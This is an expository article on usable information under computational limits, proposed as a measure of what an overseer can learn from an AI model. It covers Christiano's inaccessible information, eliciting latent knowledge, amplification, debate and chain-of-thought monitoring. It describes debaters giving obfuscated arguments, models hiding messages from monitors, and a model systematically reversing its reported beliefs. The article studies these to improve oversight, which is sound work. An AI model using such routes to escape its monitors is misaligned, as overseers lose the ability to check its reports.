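# Usable Information as a Definition of What an Overseer Can Learn from an AI Model

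## Accessible and inaccessible information, and why Shannon's measure cannot separate them

Usable information, a quantity from machine learning theory, measures how much one variable helps a particular kind of observer predict another. The classical measure, which Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s, does not depend on who is predicting. The difference matters for the oversight of AI systems because a trained model may hold knowledge that its overseer cannot extract. The overseer is the person, team or trusted AI system that has to judge what a model does or knows. Usable information might give a formal definition of what the overseer can learn, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described informally.

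Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, imagines a model that predicts very well what a person named Alice will say next. Such a model can be trained and tested by comparing its predictions with what Alice says. To predict well, the model may learn a detailed representation of Alice's thoughts, yet still be unable to answer "What is Alice thinking?" A user can then use that representation only indirectly, for instance by asking what Alice would say under different conditions. Christiano calls what Alice will say accessible and what she is thinking inaccessible. He lists other candidate pairs, such as the figures on a financial statement and how much money the holder really has, or what a computer screen shows and whether an intruder controls the machine.

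### Christiano's definition

Two mechanisms make information accessible. The first is direct checking, which makes a fact accessible if the overseer can check it using other accessible information. The second is transfer. If the simplest model that provides some accessible information X also provides information Y, then Y is accessible too. Accessible information is the smallest set of information closed under these two mechanisms, and everything else is inaccessible. "Closed" means that applying either mechanism to members of the set never leads outside it. "Smallest" means that the set contains only the information these mechanisms require it to contain.

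Forecasting shows how transfer could work. Suppose the simplest model for predicting the next day is an accurate physical simulation. The overseer can check its forecasts every day, and the same simulation, run for longer, might give a good forecast for next year. Christiano finds this sort of transfer "kind of dicey" and says he does not know whether long-term predictions are accessible.

He also says that some things are easier to check than others. An overseer can use randomised experiments to check, probabilistically, a claim about what Alice would do, but not a claim about conditions that no experiment can create. In his essay he simplifies this to whether anyone can test a claim even once during training. His definition is therefore binary even though ease of checking varies by degree, which is one reason to look for a measure.

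Learning to predict what Alice says does not transfer to describing what she thinks, though it may involve almost all of the work needed. The model still needs what Christiano calls a "last mile", some extra machinery that turns its internal representation into a description people can understand. This machinery makes a model at least somewhat more complex, so the simplest model that predicts her speech will lack it. Rewarding plausible answers about her thoughts does not clearly help, because a model can earn that reward by answering whatever the trainer wants to hear.

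A later explainer, *Introduction to inaccessible information*, defines inaccessible information more roughly as anything a model knows that an external agent cannot reliably learn. This wording shows more clearly than the original that accessibility depends on who is trying to learn the information. A radiologist and a patient looking at the same scan can check different things, so they start with different sets of accessible information.

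### Amplification and debate

If accessibility depends on the overseer, an obvious response is to make the overseer more capable. Research on this is called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as the study of whether a bounded overseer can, with substantially fewer resources, evaluate and steer a more capable system. Christiano's essay discusses two scalable oversight proposals that he helped develop, amplification and debate.

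In amplification, as described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human overseer answers a hard question by delegating subquestions to copies of the current model and combining the replies. The model is then trained to predict the answers that the human and the copies produce as a team. This makes it a better assistant in the next round, so the team can answer somewhat harder questions. An earlier post, *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016), gives the example of a question-answering system that cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The system can, however, explain how to measure solubility and report that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. The person asking then concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

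The 2018 paper tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph. The models learned to solve them almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program took the human's place, and the paper states that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks in this way.

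In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training two AI agents to win debates against each other. Each agent answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as an empirical question in any given setting.

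In their example, a debater who gives a false count of the primes below some enormous number must also give a false count for at least one half of the range. The opponent names that half, the debater splits it again, and this repeats until the two disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. The judge never sees the full count and only has to add, subtract and check that one number.

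Debate also has known limits. Irving and colleagues point out that it needs evidence, since nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. A dishonest debater can also easily produce an argument that the opponent cannot efficiently refute, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the best current guarantees cover problems that break into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way, so that the conclusion does not depend on any single subproblem.

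Suppose that a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and a debater says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, the debater has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so an opponent who checks one of the supposed supporters at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing a false report. If the debater says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false report is enough to overturn it, and the opponent has to check all 50. Stronger systems may also be harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate did best at a fixed difference in strength, but every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

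Even if both methods worked as intended, Christiano expects that there will eventually be some knowledge that amplification never produces. Models that learn from amplification will then never acquire that knowledge either, at least not in a form they report. In the terms of his 2016 post, this is an obstruction, meaning that possible systems can be divided into a lower and an upper group so that amplifying a member of the lower group never yields anything as good as a member of the upper group.

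In the post's artificial example, a person's brain encodes a random function on strings of bits, and the only way to evaluate the function is to read the person a string at one bit per second and ask for its value. A procedure that lasts N seconds cannot find the function's value on strings longer than N bits. Splitting the question into parts does not help, because a random function's values on short strings give no information about its values on long ones.

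*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a more realistic case. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery, and a prediction model predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. The model may correctly predict a picture of the diamond on its pedestal because a thief is going to tamper with the camera. The overseer sees only the picture. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that amplification or debate supplies honest AI assistants that do science and explain the results as best they can.

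They worry that the assistants may need more resources than the prediction model did to reach the same knowledge. The model acquired it by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters to reduce its errors. The assistants have to use experiments and arguments that people can follow, and there is no particular reason why this should be as efficient. In their example, a model that can explain why a protein folds the way it does could well take much more computation to train than one that predicts how it folds. If the theft exploits some physical principle outside the best understanding that people and assistants can reach with the resources they have, nobody reports it. They call this worst-case argument plausible, but concede that someone might yet show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

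In the diamond case, the fact is difficult to extract from the evidence, whereas there is no evidence about the hidden coin. A useful measure of accessible information should distinguish these cases.

### Entropy, log loss and mutual information

Suppose a predictor has to forecast the target, Y, which is the side on which a fair coin lands, by stating a probability for heads and a probability for tails before seeing the coin. The usual penalty for such a forecast is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A forecast of 50% for each side has a loss of 1 bit however the coin lands. A forecast of 90% heads has a loss of 0.15 bits if the coin lands heads and 3.32 bits if it lands tails, an average of 1.74. The lowest possible average loss for a fair coin is 1 bit, and this minimum is the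 coin's entropy, written H(Y). Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, similarly describe entropy as a measure of how predictable a variable is in a betting game.

Now let the predictor see something first. This is the source, X. If a friend who saw the coin always reports it truthfully, the predictor can put 100% on the right side and the expected loss falls from 1 bit to 0. If the friend gets it wrong one time in ten, the best forecast puts 90% on whatever the friend reports, and the expected loss is about 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the size of this fall:

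I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the lowest expected loss for a predictor who sees X. The truthful friend's report carries 1 bit of information about the coin. The unreliable friend's report carries about 0.53 bits, and a report about some other coin carries none.

Mutual information obeys the data processing inequality, so no computation on a source can increase the information the source carries about a target. Suppose the unreliable friend's report passes through a second person, who independently garbles one report in ten. The message is now wrong 18% of the time and carries only about 0.32 bits. The recipient cannot raise that figure by rewriting, summarising or otherwise processing the message. A transformation that can be undone leaves the amount of information unchanged.

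This is the right rule for an engineer designing a telephone line, because it sets a limit on what can get through. It is awkward for an overseer, because explaining, translating and decoding are all computations on a source, so none of them can add information in Shannon's sense.

### The encrypted message

Suppose that the truthful friend puts the result of the toss in a long letter and encrypts the letter with RSA, a widely used cipher in which anyone may know the key for encrypting but only the recipient holds the key for decrypting. Xu and colleagues use this cipher to make the point. A reader with unlimited time could encrypt every possible letter with the public key until one matched the ciphertext, and so recover the text. The plain letter and the encrypted one therefore carry the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict from them, which for the coin is 1 bit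 in each case. A real reader who has only the ciphertext can do no better than guess. (Some ciphers do remove the information itself. With a random secret key as long as the message, used once, every text of that length remains possible and the mutual information is zero.)

The discrepancy comes from the words "lowest possible". Shannon's quantities take the minimum over all possible predictors, including one that can break any breakable cipher. They ignore how much computation a predictor needs, so they also ignore the computation needed for what Christiano calls the last mile, however much that is.

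Shannon's measure is enough for the hidden coin case, because if a source has zero mutual information with a target, no overseer can learn anything about the target from it, with or without assistants. But we can conclude very little from a positive value, as the diamond case shows. The prediction model computes all its internal activations from the camera footage and the planned actions, so by the data processing inequality, the activations carry no more information about the diamond than the footage and plan do. By Shannon's measure, an overseer with the same footage and plan would then be at least as well informed as the model, but would still see a diamond in the footage when the real one is gone.

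Xu and colleagues propose keeping the loss and the subtraction but taking the minimum over only the predictors that a given observer can use. Under this measure, decrypting a letter can increase the information in it. Would such a measure, fitted to an overseer's real abilities, separate accessible from inaccessible information better than Shannon's does?

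## The definition of usable information

Xu and colleagues define usable information by first specifying which predictors an observer may use, then comparing the best forecasts of the target, Y, that those predictors can make with and without the source, X.

### The predictive family

A predictor, f, is a rule that takes an input and returns a probability distribution over the possible values of the target. The input is either a value x of the source or a null input, ∅, which stands for seeing nothing. Here f[x] is the distribution that the predictor returns for x, and f[x](y) is the probability that this distribution gives to y. If a predictor forecasts a 90% chance of heads whenever a friend reports heads, then f[report of heads](heads) = 0.9. Its forecast without any report is f[∅].

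Xu and colleagues write Ω for the set of all such rules, however much computation they need. A predictive family, V, is a subset of Ω that satisfies one condition, called optional ignorance. V could consist of all linear models, all neural networks with a particular architecture, or all programs that finish within a time limit. The definition leaves the choice of V open. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats this choice as a hypothesis about the form of the relationship between the source and the target.

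### Optional ignorance

Optional ignorance means that an observer can always ignore the source. Formally, for any predictor f in V and any distribution P that f returns for some input, V must also contain a predictor f′ that always returns P, so that f′[x] = P for all x and f′[∅] = P.

Without optional ignorance, usable information could be negative. Suppose a family contains a single predictor, which gives 90% to whichever side of a coin the friend reports and 50% to each side if there is no report. Suppose also that the friend has been looking at a different coin. Without a report, the expected loss is 1 bit. With one, the predictor gives the correct side 90% half the time and 10% the other half, so its expected loss is 1.74 bits. The report would then carry −0.74 bits of information, even though a forecaster could avoid the extra loss by ignoring it. Optional ignorance adds three constant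 forecasts for heads to the family: 50%, 90% and 10%. The constant 50% forecast brings the loss back to 1 bit, so the irrelevant report carries 0 bits.

Many ordinary families meet the condition, because a linear model or a neural network can ignore an input by giving it a weight of zero. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) states that most neural models meet it as long as training can adjust all of their parameters. Hewitt and colleagues describe a network that does not meet it. Its first layer has random, frozen weights that mix two inputs, so the later layers cannot use one input and ignore the other.

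Hewitt and colleagues also show that the definition does not need the null input. Real predictors have no special input for "nothing", and an observer with several sources would need a separate condition for every subset of them that might be missing, a number that doubles with each added source. Their version replaces a missing source with an arbitrary constant. It requires that, for any predictor in the family and any fixed value of that source, the family also contains a predictor that ignores the source and forecasts as the first would if the source had that value. They prove that the two versions are equivalent when there is only one source.

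### V-entropy and usable information

The V-entropy of the target is the lowest expected log loss that the family can achieve without the source, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest it can achieve with the source:

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Here E is the average over how often each combination of source and target occurs. The abbreviation "inf" stands for infimum, which is the minimum if some predictor attains it and otherwise the value that predictors in the family can approach but never quite reach. Usable information is the difference:

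I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The arrow shows that the order of the variables matters, unlike in mutual information.

Each term comes from a separate search for the best predictor, so the best predictor without the source may differ from the best one with it. To estimate the terms, Ethayarajh and colleagues train the same kind of language model twice, once on the real texts with their labels and once on empty strings with the same labels. They then compare the two models' average losses on examples neither has seen. Xu and colleagues bound the sampling error of this estimate.

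Usable information depends on the best predictor in the family, so it does not measure how well the predictor in use performs. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) compares two systems with the same source, target and predictive family. Both have 1 bit of usable information, although one classifies the target without error and the other is wrong half the time. The paper also considers a family containing only constant forecasts, which gains nothing from any source, even one that reveals the answer.

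### A worked example

Let a and b be the results of two fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1. The target Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The source is the pair (a, b), and the family is logistic regression. A predictor in this family computes a score, s = w₁a + w₂b + c, and assigns Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of zero gives a probability of 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities. Without the source, the predictor can only choose one fixed probability.

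The target is 1 half the time, so the best forecast without the source is 50% and H_V(Y) = 1 bit.

With the source, the predictor would need low scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), where Y = 0, and high scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), where Y = 1. But the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). No weights can therefore make the first two scores low and the last two high.

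The same fact gives the lowest possible loss. In nats, the loss is ln(1 + e^t), where t = s when Y = 0 and t = −s when Y = 1. Over the four equally likely outcomes, the values of t add up to zero. The function curves upwards, so the average loss is at least the loss at t = 0, which is ln 2 nats, or 1 bit. Forecasting 50% every time achieves this loss. Hence H_V(Y | X) = 1 bit, and the usable information is 0 bits.

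A predictor with weights of 4.4 on each bit and a constant of −2.2 does better than guessing in the first three cases, giving about 90% to the right answer. For (1, 1), however, it gives 99.9% to the wrong answer, and the loss of about 9.5 bits in that case raises the average loss to about 2.5 bits. The predictor still favours the right answer in three cases out of four, whereas guessing is right half the time, so an observer who counted correct answers instead of using log loss would find the two bits useful.

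Adding the product ab to the source as a third input allows the score 10a + 10b − 20ab − 5. Since Y = a + b − 2ab, this score is 5 when Y = 1 and −5 when Y = 0.

| a | b | ab | Y | Best forecast that Y = 1, from a and b | Forecast that Y = 1, with ab added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.7% |

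The loss is now about 0.01 bits, and doubling all the weights cuts it below 0.0001. No finite weights bring the loss to zero, but its infimum is zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

The Shannon information was 1 bit throughout, because the two tosses already determine the target and the product follows from the tosses. Changing the family instead of the source would have had the same effect. A small neural network with a hidden layer can compute the exclusive-or from the two original bits, so those bits carry 1 bit of usable information for a family of such networks.

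### Special cases

If V is the set of all predictors, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. For any value x of the source, the expected loss of a forecast has two parts. The first is the uncertainty that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities given x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty for any difference between the forecast and those probabilities, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

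With the friend who is wrong one time in ten, for instance, forecasting 80% instead of 90% raises the expected loss from 0.47 bits to 0.52. The set Ω contains the predictor that gives the true probabilities for every x, so this penalty disappears and the lowest expected loss is Shannon's conditional entropy. The same argument applies to the forecast without the source.

A much narrower family gives a statistic familiar from linear regression. Suppose the target is a number and every forecast is a bell curve (a normal distribution) whose variance is fixed at one half. The predictor can only choose the centre of the curve. Without the source this is a constant, μ, and with the source it is a linear function, wx + b. The loss in nats is then

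(y − centre)² + ½ ln π

so minimising log loss means minimising squared error. The lowest expected loss without the source is the variance of Y plus the constant ½ ln π. With the source, it is the mean squared error of the best linear regression plus the same constant. Subtracting gives

I_V(X → Y) = Var(Y) × R²

where R² is the fraction of the variance that the regression explains. Xu and colleagues call the result unnormalised because it still contains the variance. If the variance is 4 and the regression explains 75% of it, the usable information is 3 nats, or about 4.3 bits. The constant b matters here, because without it the predictor could not disregard x and still centre its forecast on an arbitrary value.

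This example also shows that an amount of usable information means little unless the family is specified. Suppose Y is a length and the analyst switches from metres to centimetres but leaves the variance of the forecasts at one half. The usable information becomes 10,000 times as large, while the mutual information stays the same.

Xu and colleagues derive other measures of uncertainty by changing the shape of the forecasts. If the probability falls off exponentially with distance from the centre, the V-entropy of a single number is its average distance from the best centre, plus a constant. They call this average distance the mean absolute deviation and measure it from the mean, but the best centre is the median. If the family contains every normal distribution, the V-entropy is the Shannon entropy of a normal distribution with the target's mean and variance, whatever the target's actual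 distribution.

### Basic properties

Usable information is never negative. For any forecast the family can make without the source, optional ignorance ensures that the family also contains a predictor that makes the same forecast for every value of the source. This predictor has the same expected loss, so the best loss with the source is no higher than the best loss without it.

If the source and the target are independent, the usable information is zero. For any predictor f and any value x, independence means that seeing x does not change the probabilities of the target, so the forecast f[x] has the same expected loss as if the observer had made it without seeing anything. Optional ignorance allows the observer to do that, so the loss is at least H_V(Y). This holds for every x, so it also holds on average. The source therefore cannot lower the lowest achievable loss, and by the previous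 property it cannot raise it either.

Zero mutual information implies that two variables are independent, but zero usable information does not. In the exclusive-or example, the usable information is zero even though the source completely determines the target. An overseer who measures zero usable information can conclude that the chosen family cannot use this source to reduce its log loss, but the source and target may still be related.

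The third property, monotonicity, concerns larger and smaller families. If every predictor in V also belongs to a larger family U, then

H_V(Y) ≥ H_U(Y) and H_V(Y | X) ≥ H_U(Y | X)

because a search over more predictors cannot end with a higher minimum. Xu and colleagues prove this for the two entropies only. Usable information is the difference between them, and since both can fall when the family grows, a smaller family can sometimes have more of it.

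Ethayarajh and colleagues rule this out when both families can match the target's overall distribution. H_V(Y) and H_U(Y) are then equal, so the larger family, U, has at least as much usable information as V. If U is the set of all predictors, its usable information equals the mutual information, which is therefore the upper limit for any family that can match this distribution.

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) tested monotonicity on 58 trained image classifiers. They measured how well one layer of a network could be reconstructed from another layer of the same or a different network, using three nested families of transformations. The narrowest allowed only rotations and reflections, the next added uniform scaling, and the widest allowed any linear transformation plus a constant. In every comparison, the wider family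 reconstructed the layer better. This is mathematically guaranteed when training finds the best transformation in each family, so the result mainly confirms that training came close enough.

### How computation creates usable information

The data processing inequality does not carry over to usable information. To put the RSA example formally, Xu and colleagues take X to be the encrypted message, t to be the decryption algorithm, and V to be a class of functions for processing natural language. For a label Y that such functions can predict from the plain text, such as the topic,

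I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

provided that no predictor in the family has the private key built in.

Xu and colleagues write of "invalidating" the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) holds that there is no violation, since processing only makes existing information more usable. Both agree about the mathematics. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information and remains true, but the corresponding statement about usable information is false.

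Processing cannot add usable information if the family V already includes predictors that do the same processing. Suppose that for every predictor f in V, the family also contains the predictor that first applies t to the source and then applies f. Then any forecast the observer can make from t(X) can also be made from X, so I_V(t(X) → Y) is no greater than I_V(X → Y). Multiplying a by b added usable information for logistic regression because logistic regression could not do that multiplication.

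Hewitt and colleagues describe the processing as useful "work" done on the observer's behalf. They compare assigning each distinct sentence its own integer with using the internal representations of BERT, a language model. The integers have at least as much mutual information with any property of the sentences as BERT's representations do, because they keep every sentence distinct. But they would be almost useless for predicting a sentence's grammar with a linear model. Xu and colleagues regard the value of such processing as a justification for representation learning, which trains networks to turn raw inputs such as pixels into features that simple predictors can use.

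A source can be hard to use even if nobody has hidden anything in it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict the behaviour of cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that updates in steps. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The models received a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps.

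The starting row determines the answer, so it contains all the Shannon information about the answer. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the answer as well as possible. Under rule 54 they improved slowly with more training, and under rule 30 they made no progress. The programs that generate the three datasets are almost identical, so the length of the rule doesn't explain the difference, and neither does the mutual information.

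Finzi and colleagues analyse such cases with a related measure, time-bounded entropy, which is the expected loss of a program that runs within a time limit and is chosen partly by its length. Computation can make a source easier to use, but they prove that it can also increase this entropy, making the source harder to predict. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient observer can distinguish from random bits. The string's Shannon entropy cannot exceed that of the seed, but its time-bounded entropy is close to its full length.

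Xu and colleagues ran an experiment in which Shannon's measure could not distinguish between sources. They generated videos of two handwritten digits moving according to deterministic rules, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. They then measured the usable information between frames for a family of image-prediction networks. From these measurements, an algorithm could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. The values became irregular at greater distances, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

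### Why the measure is asymmetric

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so an unlimited observer can learn as much about Y from X as about X from Y. For a limited observer, one direction can be much easier. Multiplying 83 by 97 takes a few seconds with pencil and paper, but finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes most people much longer.

Cryptographers rely on one-way functions, which have this property in an extreme form. Finzi and colleagues call a function h one-way if some polynomial-time algorithm can compute it but none can reliably reverse it. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Given h(x) for a random x, the chance that such an algorithm finds any input with the same output must shrink faster than one over any polynomial in the input's length. Cryptographers assume that one-way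 functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

Xu and colleagues take V to contain all functions computable in polynomial time and conclude that

I_V(X → h(X)) ≫ I_V(h(X) → X)

An observer who sees x can compute h(x), so the left side is large. The right side is smaller because an observer who sees h(x) would have to invert h to recover x.

How much smaller depends on the function. To be one-way, a function only has to make recovering the whole input infeasible. Suppose a function copies the first half of its input into its output and scrambles the second half with a one-way function. Nobody can efficiently recover the whole input, so the function is one-way, but an observer can read half of the input directly from the output. The "≫" therefore needs a stronger assumption than that h is one-way.

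Finzi and colleagues prove a weaker statement for one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that match each input with exactly one output of the same length. They compare the total uncertainty in predicting the input and then the output with the total in the opposite order. In Shannon's theory, the two totals are equal. For a polynomial-time observer, the total is higher when the output comes first, and the difference grows faster than the logarithm of the input's length, n.

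The logarithm appears because a predictor with low loss can be used to guess the input. Suppose an efficient predictor could predict the input from the output with an average loss of c log₂ n bits, for some constant c. A guess drawn from its forecasts would then be the right input with probability at least 1/n^c. This probability shrinks too slowly for the function to be one-way, so the loss must eventually exceed c log₂ n bits for every constant c. However, log n is much smaller than n for long inputs, so the guaranteed difference may be small compared with the n bits in the input.

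Finzi and colleagues also found the asymmetry in trained models. With only eight steps of rule 30, a model predicting the final row from the starting row reached the Shannon minimum, but the loss of a model predicting in reverse stayed above that minimum. Researchers believe that rule 30 is one-way but have not proved it. In a second experiment, models saw chess games either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. Given enough computation, the loss was higher when the final position came first, although nothing in chess is designed to be hard to reverse.

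The asymmetry of usable information can help when a question has a direction, such as which genes regulate which others. Xu and colleagues tested this on a simulated dataset with 20 genes and 660 data points, using cubic polynomials with fixed normal noise as predictors. Their method detected the true links more accurately than four standard estimators of mutual information, which give the same score to "gene A regulates gene B" and "gene B regulates gene A".

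## Using the definition to say what an overseer can reach

Let V be the set of predictors that a particular overseer can use. A fact Y is more accessible to that overseer from a source X when I_V(X → Y) is larger. If no predictor in V does better at predicting Y with X than without it, Y is inaccessible to the overseer from X, even if a more capable reader could work it out. Fitting V to a real person or team is a separate problem, so for now we take V as given.

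No published work appears to explicitly propose this definition for overseers. The definition combines Christiano's question from AI alignment with a measure that machine learning researchers have mostly used for other purposes, such as studying what a network's internal representations encode. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest published use. It studies monitors, which are models that read another model's reasoning or output and predict whether it has some property, such as cheating on a coding test. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) is also close, since it treats a hidden message as a difference in usable information between agents that can decode it and agents that cannot.

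### Answers, reasoning or activations

A developer can show the overseer the model's answers, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering) or its internal activations. Anwar and colleagues prove that, for unlimited observers, the best monitor given both the activations and the reasoning text is at least as accurate as the best one given only the text. The gain in accuracy is at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information, in nats, that the activations add about the target. For example, if they add 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points.

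Optional ignorance ensures that giving a limited overseer the activations in addition to the text cannot worsen its best forecast. Replacing the text with the activations can worsen it, because someone who understands a sentence may learn nothing from the thousands of numbers that produced it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a drone that sends its laser scans to a human operator. The operator sees every point in the scan but cannot interpret the points, while the drone can judge the shapes and distances of the objects around it. They call the scan "observable" to the operator because the operator has immediate access to it. They attribute the drone's advantage to a better model of the world, and explicitly leave aside advantages that come from more computing power. Usable information covers both kinds of advantage,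 because V limits what the operator can do with the scan whether the operator lacks a good model of the world or computing power.

The best source also depends on what the overseer wants to know. Anwar and colleagues expect the reasoning text to reveal properties of the overall plan more often than low-level details. For example, a chain of thought might describe a correct recursive algorithm, but the program might crash because of a choice the model makes only when it writes the code, such as copying a large matrix at every call. An overseer who wants to know whether the program will crash therefore needs to see the code.

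Activations raise a further difficulty because a network can store a fact without acting on it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that an independent probe, a decoder applied to the activations, can recover chosen content. The probe can recover this content even when the content has almost no influence on what the model does. In one test, altering the content changed the model's behaviour by only about 0.003.

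Hewitt accepts this limitation in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*. He argues that developers may adapt a network for many tasks, so it is worth knowing what information they could easily extract from it, even if the network's current predictions don't depend on that information. That argument is weaker for an overseer who wants to know why a particular model did something.

### The truth or the model's belief

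An overseer may want to know whether something is true or whether the model believes it. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value the model considers most probable. When the model is wrong, the same source can make the model's belief accessible but leave the truth largely inaccessible.

Suppose a model reads reports from a weather station and answers whether the wind blew that day. Wind blows on half of all days. The station's gauge works on half of all days, independently of the weather, and is stuck at "no wind" on the rest. The model trusts the gauge and reports its belief honestly, so it answers "wind" on a quarter of the days. The overseer can attach any probability to each answer.

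The overseer starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the model's belief, and the answer removes all of it. The overseer also starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the wind. An answer of "wind" removes that uncertainty, but after "no wind" there is still a one in three chance that the wind blew. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.69 bits, so the answer provides only 0.31 bits about the wind. A second gauge that always works would instead provide 1 bit about the wind and 0.31 bits about the model's belief.

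Neither figure measures honesty. A model that always reports the opposite of its belief gives the overseer as much usable information about that belief as an honest model would, if V contains a predictor that reverses the answers. The overseer would still have to discover that the answers need reversing.

The better target depends on the purpose. Someone guarding a diamond wants to know where it is, whereas someone investigating whether a model lied needs to know what it believed. Friedl and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently capable agents in suitable environments, the two targets coincide if the agent is in a position to guess the fact correctly, so its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones.

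The two targets also differ in how easily an overseer can estimate usable information about them, because the estimate requires examples where the target's value is known. An overseer can collect these for facts about the world that someone can check, but Friedl and colleagues point out that a model's beliefs may be hidden from its developers.

### Bits, shares and thresholds

Reporting accessibility in bits puts different sources and targets on a common scale, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes as the framework's key strength. But a count of bits can make a rare fact look unimportant. If one program in 100 contains a backdoor, the overseer starts with only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether a given program has one. A source that exposes every backdoor therefore carries 0.08 bits, less than the 0.12 bits carried by a source that predicts a fair coin correctly 70% of the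 time.

Dividing by the V-entropy of the target corrects this. The first source then removes 100% of the uncertainty and the second removes 12%. The division works less well for numerical targets. In the earlier regression example, with a variance of 4 and 75% of it explained, the usable information is 3 nats out of a V-entropy of 4.57 nats, or 66%. Changing the unit from metres to centimetres raises the share to 75%, although the overseer has learned nothing more.

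A third option is to set a threshold and call everything above it accessible. Anwar and colleagues calculate how much mutual information a chain of thought must add before a monitor can reach a given accuracy. For a yes-or-no target with 1 bit of initial uncertainty, the minimum is 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%.

For some families, usable information can fall below these minimums. In the exclusive-or example, logistic regression could pick the right answer three times out of four with 0 bits of usable information. The minimums hold if the overseer can attach the same confidence to every guess. An overseer who is right 90% of the time and always gives their guess a probability of 90% has an expected loss of 0.469 bits, which leaves at least 0.531 bits of usable information.

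An overseer can also use the loss in bits to work out a minimum accuracy. A forecast that favours the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question has a loss of at least 1 bit, so the error rate cannot exceed the average loss in bits. Reducing the average loss from 1 bit to 0.01 therefore guarantees at least 99% accuracy. Setting a threshold gives a yes-or-no verdict, as Christiano's definition does, but someone has to decide how many errors are tolerable for the fact in question.

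### What the overseer already knows

An overseer normally knows something before seeing the source, such as the prompt or general facts about the subject. Call this B. Conditional usable information is the further reduction in loss that the source provides:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X)

Without B, the measure would credit a model's report for facts that the overseer could already work out. Conditioning on B can also increase the amount of usable information. In the exclusive-or example, the second toss alone carries no information about whether the two tosses differ, but it carries a full bit for an overseer who already knows the first toss and whose family can compute the exclusive-or. Knowing the decryption key likewise increases the usable information in a ciphertext.

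Hewitt and colleagues introduced this quantity in 2021 to fix a problem with probing, in which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a network's internal representation. Researchers usually subtracted the probe's score on a baseline, such as the word alone, from its score on the representation. They illustrate the problem with a sentence that uses "record" as both a noun and a verb. A probe that sees each word without its context gives both occurrences the same label, and gets 75% of the words in the sentence right.

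Suppose a representation encodes a word's part of speech only when it is not the usual one for that word. A probe on the representation alone gets 25% right. Subtracting the 75% baseline from the words alone gives −50 percentage points, which makes the representation look worthless. But a probe given both the word and the representation gets everything right, so the representation adds 25 points to what the words already provide.

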